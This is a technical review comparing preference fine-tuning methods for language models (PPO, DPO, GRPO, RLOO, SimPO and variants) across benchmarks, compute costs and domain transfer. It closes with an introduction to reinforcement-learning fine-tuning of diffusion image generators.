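The category means hide large differences between datasets. PPO's lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. On that dataset, safety fell from the SFT model's 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO trails DPO on safety by an average of 0.2 points. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's lead in reasoning and much of its deficit in truthfulness.

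Compared with the SFT model, PPO gained 1.3 points in coding on average and DPO lost 1.6, so more than half of PPO's coding lead over DPO comes from DPO's decline. The PPO models were also far more likely to write out their steps before answering a mathematics problem, which may explain part of their lead in reasoning.

The choice of data affects results much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score varies by 6.3 points across these five datasets, while switching to PPO adds at most 1.2. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beats PPO trained on any of the other four. UltraFeedback has two sets of labels, one based on a single overall score and one based on the average of separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Using the averaged scores instead of the overall score raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, as much as the average gain from switching to PPO.

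Newer models show a similar spread. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO training on five public datasets with fixed settings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average across 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2 to 54.0, compared with 50.1 before preference training. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it ranged from 57.0 to 59.6. The datasets also differ in size, so data quality does not explain all of the spread. In four of them, an independent reward model's scores matched the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. By filtering the pairs, Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture that was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results.

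In the table, PPO's lead over DPO is as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, as on any other. That result doesn't support the claim in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), which cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good.

PPO can train on unlabelled prompts, which can raise or lower its benchmark scores. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, PPO raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix lowered the overall average slightly for Tülu 2, and from 65.8 to 58.9 for a Llama 3 model.

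### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains when DPO and RLHF should differ in quality, assuming unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation for both. It measures quality as the true reward minus the KL penalty. Under these assumptions, any difference must come from a reward model that can't represent the true preferences or a policy that can't represent the best behaviour.

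| Reward model | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Adequate | Equal |
| Adequate | Too limited | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Too limited | Adequate | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Too limited | Too limited | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

A poor reward model hurts RLHF because the policy then optimises the wrong scores. The reason a limited policy should hurt DPO more is less obvious. Suppose a prompt has three outputs with true rewards of 3, 0 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta=1$. The best possible policy gives output 1 a probability of 91%.

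Now suppose the policy has a single adjustable number $c$, so that output 1 is always $c$ times as likely as output 2, which is $c$ times as likely as output 3. Labellers prefer output 1 to either of the others 95% of the time and are evenly split between outputs 2 and 3. DPO fits $c$ to all three comparisons. The even split pulls $c$ towards 1, and the best fit is about 3.3, which gives output 1 a probability of 71%. RLHF with an accurate reward model finds the $c$ that earns the most reward after the KL penalty. Treating outputs 2 and 3 unequally barely lowers this total, because both are rare when $c$ is large. The best value is about 14, which gives output 1 a probability of 93%. On the shared objective, DPO's policy scores 1.80, RLHF's scores 1.96, and the best possible policy scores 2.00.

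Online DPO would do better than offline DPO in this example, because a policy that favours output 1 would rarely sample outputs 2 and 3 together. But Shi and colleagues prove that in other cases online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme meant to approximate RLHF's objective. When the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express the same rewards, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

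A DPO policy is expected to limit performance more often than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score finished answers, while the policy has to estimate the value of every token accurately, which depends on how the reference model is likely to continue after that token.

Shi and colleagues also argue that DPO needs more data than a reward model. If the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model's error after $n$ pairs can shrink in proportion to $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks as $d/n$. The saving looks modest for realistic numbers. They cite a study in which $k$ was 4% to 8% of $d$. With 4,096 features and $k$ at 5% of $d$, the reward model's error would be about 2.4 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants. The faster rate also applies to an estimator that strictly caps the number of features and is hard to compute. The practical alternative's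 guaranteed error falls only as $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's.

Their experiments used GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and treated an existing reward model as the ground truth. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was limited and worse when the reward model was limited. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, separately trained reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

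It is harder to tell which case applies to an ordinary training run. Shi and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' tests on SafeRLHF and APPS as examples of a perfect reward. That description fits APPS, where test cases supplied the reward, but on SafeRLHF PPO used a learned reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* provides a more direct test because it changed only the reward model. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8 and its GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%. Both gains are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect is small outside mathematics.

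### Newer results and a measured cost

Later evidence strengthens the case that fresh samples matter more than the loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well and that both clearly beat offline DPO. DPO with only occasional updates to its sampling model performed nearly as well as the fully online version. The study's conclusions don't cover PPO, but they suggest that online training with a different loss would keep much of PPO's lead over offline DPO. Iterative DPO's poor code scores in 2024 seem to contradict this, but the reason may be that its training pairs included dataset solutions that the policy hadn't written.

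*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared PPO and DPO on small models and found that neither was consistently better. On SmolLM-3B, PPO scored 4.94 and DPO 4.70. On Llama-3.2-3B, DPO scored 6.45 and PPO 6.23. On both models, the lower-scoring method also scored below the model it started from. On a third model, the two methods were 0.02 apart. These differences are weak evidence for either method because they are small and preference training barely improved the models.

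The clearest cost figures come from Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*. Their method is a variant of DPO that scores the reasoning in each answer and gives less weight to unreliable pairs, with ordinary DPO and PPO as baselines on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In human evaluations, PPO beat DPO on all six tasks:

| Task | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 59.2% | 62.0% |
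| MATH, a small subset | 34.1% | 35.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, a subset | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Open question answering | 45.0 | 45.4 |
| Summarisation, win rate | 60.5% | 63.7% |
| Dialogue, win rate | 64.7% | 67.9% |

Each evaluation used only 200 examples, so the standard error of each score is around 3.4 points and none of these gaps is convincing by itself. The agreement across six tasks is stronger evidence.

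Abas and colleagues then measured how many A100 GPU-hours each method needed to reach a 65% win rate on dialogue. Few papers compare methods at equal quality. DPO took 48 GPU-hours, PPO took 67 and TUR-DPO took 42, so PPO needed 1.4 times as much as DPO. PPO's total includes rollouts, but the paper doesn't mention training the reward model. Two of ten PPO runs also crashed. If each crash wastes a whole run, a successful PPO run takes about 84 GPU-hours on average, or 1.7 times as much as DPO.

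Several of the paper's other figures are inconsistent with these hours. The paper estimates carbon emissions from a power draw of 400 watts per GPU, a data-centre overhead factor of 1.3 and 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 0.208 kg per GPU-hour.

| Method | GPU-hours | Emissions by the formula (kg) | Emissions as printed (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUR-DPO | 42 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
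| DPO | 48 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| PPO | 67 | 13.9 | 28.0 |

The printed emissions for DPO and PPO are twice what the formula gives. Either the emissions are wrong or the true hours were about 96 for DPO and 135 for PPO. Either way, PPO takes 1.4 times as many hours as DPO, but TUR-DPO's reduction in hours relative to DPO would be much larger if the doubled hours are correct.

The text also gives TUR-DPO an overhead of about 15% relative to DPO, although its 42 hours is 12.5% less than DPO's 48. The paper's token counts don't support the explanation that TUR-DPO took longer per training step but needed fewer steps. TUR-DPO used 3.1 billion preference tokens to reach 65%, and DPO used 3.6 billion. With 15% more time per token, TUR-DPO would have needed about 47.5 hours.

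The token counts are doubtful. Full fine-tuning with DPO takes about eight operations per parameter for each token, including the reference model's forward pass. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 billion tokens, that is $2\times10^{20}$ operations, or 180 hours on an A100 running at its theoretical maximum. Going by the average lengths that Abas and colleagues list, their whole dataset has about 173 million tokens, so 3.6 billion would mean 21 passes. The 48 GPU-hours are easier to believe. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a DPO run on Llama-3-8B that took 4 hours and 20 minutes on four A100s, or about 17 GPU-hours, which is the same order of magnitude.

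*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives a much higher figure for PPO, four to eight times the usual training budget, but reports no measurement to support it. The two figures may describe different workloads. Dialogue answers in Abas and colleagues' data average only 75 tokens, which keeps generation short, and PPO's compute relative to offline DPO should rise with longer answers.

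## Simpler methods against PPO and DPO on language tasks

Most lighter methods for text either drop PPO's critic or change the DPO loss. Whether a critic is worth its compute depends largely on batch size and task length. Changing the DPO loss has mostly made little difference. The largest exception is a poor result for SimPO, which comes from runs at settings its designers don't recommend.

### REINFORCE and RLOO against PPO

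Ahmadian and colleagues argued early on, in 2024, against using a critic. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on the HH-RLHF dialogues. GPT-4 compared each model's outputs on 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries or preferred replies in the datasets.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Average tokens, dialogue, Llama |
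|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four outputs per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RLOO, two outputs | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RAFT, four outputs | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

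The paper's best-known claim is that REINFORCE beats PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. That range refers to the vanilla policy gradient, which is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping or probability ratio. This method still trains a critic, the network that predicts the baseline. In the table, it leads PPO by 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. REINFORCE with a running average as its baseline has no critic and beats PPO by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

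RLOO with four outputs beats PPO by 10.3 to 32.1 points and also leads RAFT and DPO in every column. Some of those leads are small, such as the 2.2 points over DPO on Llama, which is about one standard error for 1,000 prompts. RLOO also has to generate four outputs per prompt, while DPO generates none.

RLOO and RAFT differ more when the reward model is unreliable. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward scores, RAFT's reward fell much further than RLOO's. One wrong score can change which output RAFT imitates, whereas some of the errors average out across RLOO's outputs.

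Critics often object that a well-tuned PPO would beat REINFORCE, and there is good reason to doubt the PPO runs here. On Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, about a dozen words, and PPO lost to DPO by 30 points. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on HH-RLHF, using the next generation of Llama at the same size. They also showed that PPO can do very badly on harder tasks when a few settings are wrong.

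In the table, switching from PPO to the vanilla policy gradient, which still has a learned baseline, recovers 20 of the 32 points between PPO and RLOO on Llama. This suggests that most of PPO's deficit came from the way it used the critic, or from something else in the PPO set-up, and a better PPO run might have avoided it. Xu and colleagues' results make RLOO's win over PPO here less convincing, but they don't show that a tuned PPO would win, because the study didn't test REINFORCE.

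### Why batch size matters

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, suggests that both sides can be right. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In each comparison, PPO and GRPO maximised the same objective from the same starting model, with the same batch size (the number of attempts per update), but differed in how they estimated advantages.

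Their explanation concerns the direction of the update. Let $g$ be the true gradient of the expected reward, and $\hat g$ the estimate from one attempt. Two quantities describe an estimator. Its *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average estimate and $g$, so an estimator that points the right way on average has $c=1$. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance of $\hat g$ divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of $B$ attempts, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

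$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$, but the cosine in the formula cannot exceed $c$. A critic that reduces noise therefore helps most with small batches. If the critic's errors also change the direction of the average gradient, a larger batch does not correct this.

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 200, while GRPO has 1.0 and 1,000. With 100 attempts per update, PPO's expected cosine is 0.46 and GRPO's is 0.30. With 10,000, PPO's is 0.79 and GRPO's is 0.95. Setting the two formulas equal gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

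$$B^*=\frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}}-c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2-c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2}=\frac{640-200}{0.36}\approx1{,}200$$

Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average gradient points in exactly the right direction but is too short. The baseline includes each output's own reward, which multiplies the average gradient by $1-1/G$ for a group of $G$ outputs. With four outputs, the average gradient is three-quarters of its proper length.

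How well PPO aligns a model depends on how much it relies on the critic's intermediate predictions, a practice called *bootstrapping*. The parameter $\lambda$ controls this, but the effect of a fixed $\lambda$ depends on the answer's length. With $\lambda=0.99$ and a 1,000-token answer, the final reward has a weight of only $0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$ in the first token's advantage, so the critic determines nearly all of it. Wei and colleagues therefore set $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. For long answers, this makes the final reward's weight at the first token about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of length. That weight is 0.00005 for $\alpha=0.1$ (heavy bootstrapping), 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$ (light bootstrapping).

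Longer tasks should make the critic useful over a wider range of batch sizes, because gradient noise can grow with the number of tokens, $H$. Each token contributes a gradient term that averages zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their average squared lengths add up. If each average squared length is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain REINFORCE estimate is at most $CH$. This is only an upper limit, so Wei and colleagues measured the noise in two simulated control tasks. Lengthening the episodes from 5 actions to 200 raised GRPO's noise scale from 13 to 533 for a pendulum, and from 144 to 4,032 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot.

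They also checked the cosine formula, using about two million attempts to estimate the true gradient. Its median prediction error was 0.003 for HalfCheetah and 0.015 for the pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint from update 500 onwards. It had lower noise in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce noise, which is supposed to be the reason for using one.

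Results on the control tasks mostly matched the theory. GRPO outperformed PPO with heavy bootstrapping on the pendulum at every batch size when episodes had 5 actions. It needed a batch size of 256 to do so with 25 actions, and 65,536 with 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO with light bootstrapping still led at the largest batch size tested.

### Results on mathematics and terminal tasks

The language-model runs covered mathematics and terminal use. Qwen2.5-3B answered mathematics problems in up to 4,096 tokens and scored 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen3.5-4B acted as an agent that typed commands into a terminal for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the final state of the machine. The table gives the average score across five mathematics benchmarks and across two terminal benchmarks.

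| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
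| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | | 39.1 | 38.5 |

Wei and colleagues count a lead only when it exceeds twice its standard error. By that rule, on mathematics tasks, GRPO leads heavily bootstrapped PPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and above. It matches PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ from a batch size of 1,024 and PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ from 256. On terminal tasks, it matches both versions of PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch size tested.

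In mathematics, batch size matters more than the critic. The best PPO version leads GRPO by at most 2.7 points, while increasing GRPO's batch size from 4 to 1,024 adds 8.0 points. All the mathematics runs had the same number of updates, so larger batches also meant far more generated answers.

PPO's lead is larger on the terminal tasks, at up to 5.9 points, but the evidence is weaker. Each setting had only one training seed, and the standard errors reflect only repeated tests of the same trained model. Which of the two PPO versions scores higher also changes between batch sizes of 128 and 512, which could reflect variation between training runs.

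PPO also covered more tasks than GRPO. Each update used a batch of 128 attempts. GRPO used 16 attempts per task, so it covered 8 tasks per update, while PPO used one attempt per task and covered 128. Over 200 updates, GRPO could cover at most 1,600 of the 14,101 training tasks, while PPO had enough attempts to go through the whole set almost twice. Wei and colleagues found that group size had only a small effect on gradient direction in mathematics and the control tasks at the largest batch. They didn't check this for the terminal agents, so some of PPO's lead there may come from training on more tasks.

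PPO's critics had another advantage, which was access to information hidden from the policy. In mathematics they were given the reference answer and solution, and on terminal tasks the grading tests and the target state. This access made little difference in mathematics, where benchmark averages with and without it were within 0.3 points of each other. Wei and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the terminal agents.

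### GPU-hours with and without a critic

A critic adds compute to every update, but it can reduce the number of attempts needed. On terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and a batch size of 128 scored 33.8 after an estimated 91 H100 GPU-hours. GRPO needed 342 GPU-hours and a batch size of 512 to reach a similar score, 32.9. At a batch size of 2,048, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute than PPO.

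The 91 GPU-hours exclude the critic's pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the PPO runs on terminal tasks. Someone training a single agent would have to add it, for a total of about 141 GPU-hours, or about 41% of GRPO's 342. The hours are estimates of what an efficient implementation would need, excluding idle time. For the terminal runs, Wei and colleagues counted the generated tokens and assumed a constant speed of 1,583 tokens per second on each GPU.

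On mathematics tasks, PPO with heavy bootstrapping was among the most efficient choices at small compute budgets. GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 reached the highest average score and used less compute than any run with a larger batch.

This study uses only verifiable rewards, so it provides no direct evidence about learning from preferences. Its account of bias and noise should still apply, because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Chat replies are usually much shorter than a terminal session, so a critic should probably matter less for them. Ahmadian and colleagues' results, from replies averaging about 100 tokens or fewer, also suggest this.

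Reward-model scores could cause a problem for GRPO that pass-or-fail rewards don't, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With 16 outputs and rewards of 0 or 1, a group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24, which limits how much the division can magnify the advantages. Continuous scores have no such minimum. On the pendulum with 25 actions, some groups' standard deviations were hundreds of times larger than others' by the end of training, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it. The division made almost no difference in the other control tasks. People who train with GRPO on reward-model scores can check how much these standard deviations vary before deciding whether to keep the division.

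### Eight methods in one code base

Li varied the loss, whereas Wei and colleagues varied the advantage estimate. He implemented 51 algorithms in a single code base, so the offline methods differed only in their loss functions. The main comparison covers eight of them (SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three versions of GRPO) and doesn't include PPO.

All runs started from instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models and trained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems. The figures below are percentages of correct answers on the GSM8K test set.

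| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO, token-level loss | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

Li's main conclusion is that rankings reverse with scale. SimPO is last among the offline methods in the first three columns and first at 7 billion parameters, while SFT falls from near the top to the bottom.

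The scoring rule has a lot to do with this. The table counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. At 3 billion parameters, the starting model scored 10.7% by this rule but 62.9% by a flexible rule that accepts answers in other formats. The 3B column therefore mostly measures formatting. At 7 billion parameters, the flexible rule changes the order:

| Method at 7B | Strict format | Flexible format |
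|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |

SimPO falls from first to fourth, and DPO leads. Li also attributes SimPO's rise to better formatting but still recommends it for models with 7 billion parameters or more, advice that makes sense only if the strict format is what matters.

The 7B results also come from effectively one run per method. The code didn't pass the random seed to the component that orders the training data, so the repeated offline runs were identical. Li fixed the bug and retrained the offline methods at 1.5B parameters, where SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7% over three seeds. He didn't retrain the 7B models. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7B, which is less than its 4.7-point drop at 1.5B.

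The differences between methods nearly disappear outside GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder benchmark with 5,000 problems. The standard error on MATH is about 0.6 points, so the differences there are too small to rank the methods. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models' scores also spanned only 0.5 points and stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's.

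GRPO gave the best result at 1.5 billion parameters, 8.9 points above DPO and 3.6 above SFT. It took about 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for DPO and 0.23 for SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO took 6.1 GPU-hours and did slightly worse than DPO and SFT. Li suggests that the larger model solved enough problems unaided to learn from its own answers. He had no GRPO results for the two larger models, so the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage holds at those sizes.

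The other two versions of GRPO did much worse. One reached 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters after only one epoch. The other scored 5.2%. Clipping applied to most of its tokens and its KL divergence was no longer a valid number, so the score probably reflects a failed run more than a property of the method.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li separately compared DPO with 19 alternative losses at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by luck, so he required a p-value below 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. None of the 19 beat DPO by that standard, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

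The test isn't precise enough to support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss changes scores by only about one point. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With five seeds each, an equally noisy variant would have to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the test. ORPO scored 53.9% to DPO's 49.8%, a 4.1-point lead with a p-value of 0.013. The result rules out a very large improvement, but an improvement of several points remains possible.

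ORPO's position is also consistent with the study's other results, because its loss includes a supervised term and SFT was the best offline method at this size. When correct answers are available, training directly on them may help more than comparing them with wrong ones.

### SimPO's settings and training time

Meng and colleagues claim, mainly from chat benchmarks, that SimPO is consistently better than DPO. Li's results cast doubt on that consistency, but he didn't test SimPO as its designers intended. He says that he ran every variant at its published default settings, yet he gave SimPO a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5. The recommended $\beta$ is at least twenty times as high.

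This changes the loss's target, $\gamma/\beta$, for how far the preferred answer's average log-probability per token should exceed the rejected answer's. At $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the target is 0.25, which means the preferred answer's tokens are on average about 1.3 times as likely as the rejected answer's. At $\beta=0.1$ with the same $\gamma$, the target is 5, which means they are about 148 times as likely. If the preferred answer's tokens had an average probability of 0.5, the rejected answer's would need to average about 0.003.

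The lower $\beta$ also nearly removes the mechanism that reduces the weight of pairs the model already ranks correctly. If $\Delta$ is the current lead, the gradient weight is $\sigma(\gamma-\beta\Delta)$:

| Lead per token | Weight, $\beta=2$ | Weight, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

At Li's setting, a pair with a lead of 2 has almost the same weight as one with no lead, so training keeps pushing apart answers it has already separated. This may explain some of SimPO's poor results on the smaller models, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the same settings gave the best strict score at 7 billion parameters. Only a run at the recommended values would show how much of the 11.5-point deficit comes from the settings.

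SimPO's time saving over DPO is better established. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four A100s, *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* reports 3 hours 11 minutes for SimPO and 4 hours 20 minutes for DPO, a saving of 27%, which is close to the 25% expected from the operation count. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one H100, Li measured 14 minutes for SimPO and 20 for DPO.

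His 7B runs took about 330 and 360 minutes, a saving of only 8%. They took about 27 times as long as his 3B runs, although the model is little more than twice as large. Something other than arithmetic probably took up most of the time, which would make the saving from skipping the reference model look small.

On Llama, SimPO took 12.7 GPU-hours, 4.6 fewer than DPO. One extra SimPO run to tune settings takes as many GPU-hours as SimPO saves over almost three runs. Storing and reusing DPO's reference probabilities would also remove most of SimPO's advantage when someone tries several settings on the same preference pairs.

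### Performance outside the training domain

All these tests used either standard benchmarks or prompts similar to the training data. Karouzos and colleagues tested how well DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO carry over to a different domain, by training Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one domain and testing them on another. The domain pairs were Reddit posts and news articles for summarisation, engineering and cooking for question answering, and cybercrime and violence for safety. They did not test SimPO.

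The clearest differences appeared in summarisation. For the Llama results below, both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data, and GPT-5-nano compared the outputs with human-written summaries.

| Method | Win rate on Reddit | Win rate on news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 |
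| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | $-15.4$ |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the training domain and that GRPO is more robust. The gaps support this, but DPO, PPO and GRPO have almost the same win rates on news articles. DPO has a large gap because it does much better on Reddit posts. PPO's gap is negative partly because it scores 15 points lower than the SFT model on Reddit, a drop that Karouzos and colleagues attribute in part to unstable training. The win rate on news articles is therefore a better measure of performance on the new domain than the gap.

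The OLMo results support online methods less strongly. When SFT used both domains and preference training used only Reddit, DPO won 66.9% of comparisons on news articles, while GRPO won 55.9% and PPO won 42.9%.

In question answering, the gaps between domains stayed within about 8 points in either direction. Part of this apparent robustness came from the judge. Models trained on engineering questions often gave cooking advice in the style of an engineer, and the judge accepted it. With a second judge instructed to penalise this mismatch in style, the win rate of Llama trained with DPO on engineering data fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

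KTO without a separate SFT stage did best on safety among the methods trained only on cybercrime data. OLMo gave safe answers to 48.2% of the prompts about violence before training, 58.1% after DPO and 76.5% after KTO.

Data from the new domain helped more than any choice of method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries of news articles, then treated each as preferred to the original summary in the dataset. Llama's win rates on news rose to 83.4% with SFT alone, 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO, 80.2% with GRPO and 78.5% with DPO. Preference training therefore brought no gain beyond imitating the larger model's summaries. A tenth of this data worked about as well for all four offline methods.

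The summaries also became less varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured this by generating 16 summaries of each article with Llama and comparing their meanings, scoring more varied sets higher. SFT on Reddit data scored 0.46 and DPO scored 0.24. With the larger model's summaries as training data, the offline preference methods fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while PPO scored 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. After DPO on this data, about 10% of the summaries followed a single template that opened with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of human-written summaries. The judge compared one summary at a time, so its win rates didn't reflect the repetition.

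## How preference fine-tuning works for image generators

PPO and DPO both use the probability of an output, which for a language model is the product of its token probabilities. Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise from the whole image over many steps. The probability that such a model produces a given finished image is hard to compute, so preference fine-tuning works with the individual denoising steps instead.

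### From noise to an image

Generation starts from random noise. Each *denoising step* runs the network once on the current noisy image and the prompt, and produces a slightly less noisy image. After perhaps 10 to 50 steps, the noise is gone. The network usually works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end.

To train a flow model, one mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

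$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict the *velocity* $\epsilon-x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. Generation follows this direction backwards in small steps of size $\Delta$:

$$x_{t-\Delta}=x_t-\Delta\,v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

where $c$ is the prompt. Suppose one number in the image has a clean value of 0.8 and its noise is $-0.4$. At $t=0.5$ the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is $-1.2$. A step of 0.1 gives $0.2+0.12=0.32$, which is exactly the mixture at $t=0.4$.

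The generator takes many small steps because the network can't perfectly predict the clean image from a very noisy one. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) explains that a very noisy image is compatible with many clean ones, and that the network predicts their average. One large step would therefore produce a blur, while small steps let the prediction sharpen as the image takes shape.

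Diffusion models work similarly, but their networks usually predict the noise instead of the velocity. Many of their samplers also add a little fresh noise at every step, and this randomness makes reinforcement learning possible.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as an action by a policy, which takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image as input and outputs the next image. The reward is zero until the last step, when a scorer rates the finished image. They call the resulting family of algorithms denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

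The probability of a finished image is out of reach, but the probability of one step is easy to compute. The sampler draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network and whose standard deviation $\sigma_t$ is fixed, so

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

Raising this log-probability moves the mean towards the image that the sampler happened to draw. Training does this at every step if the finished image scored well, and moves the means away from the drawn images if it scored badly.

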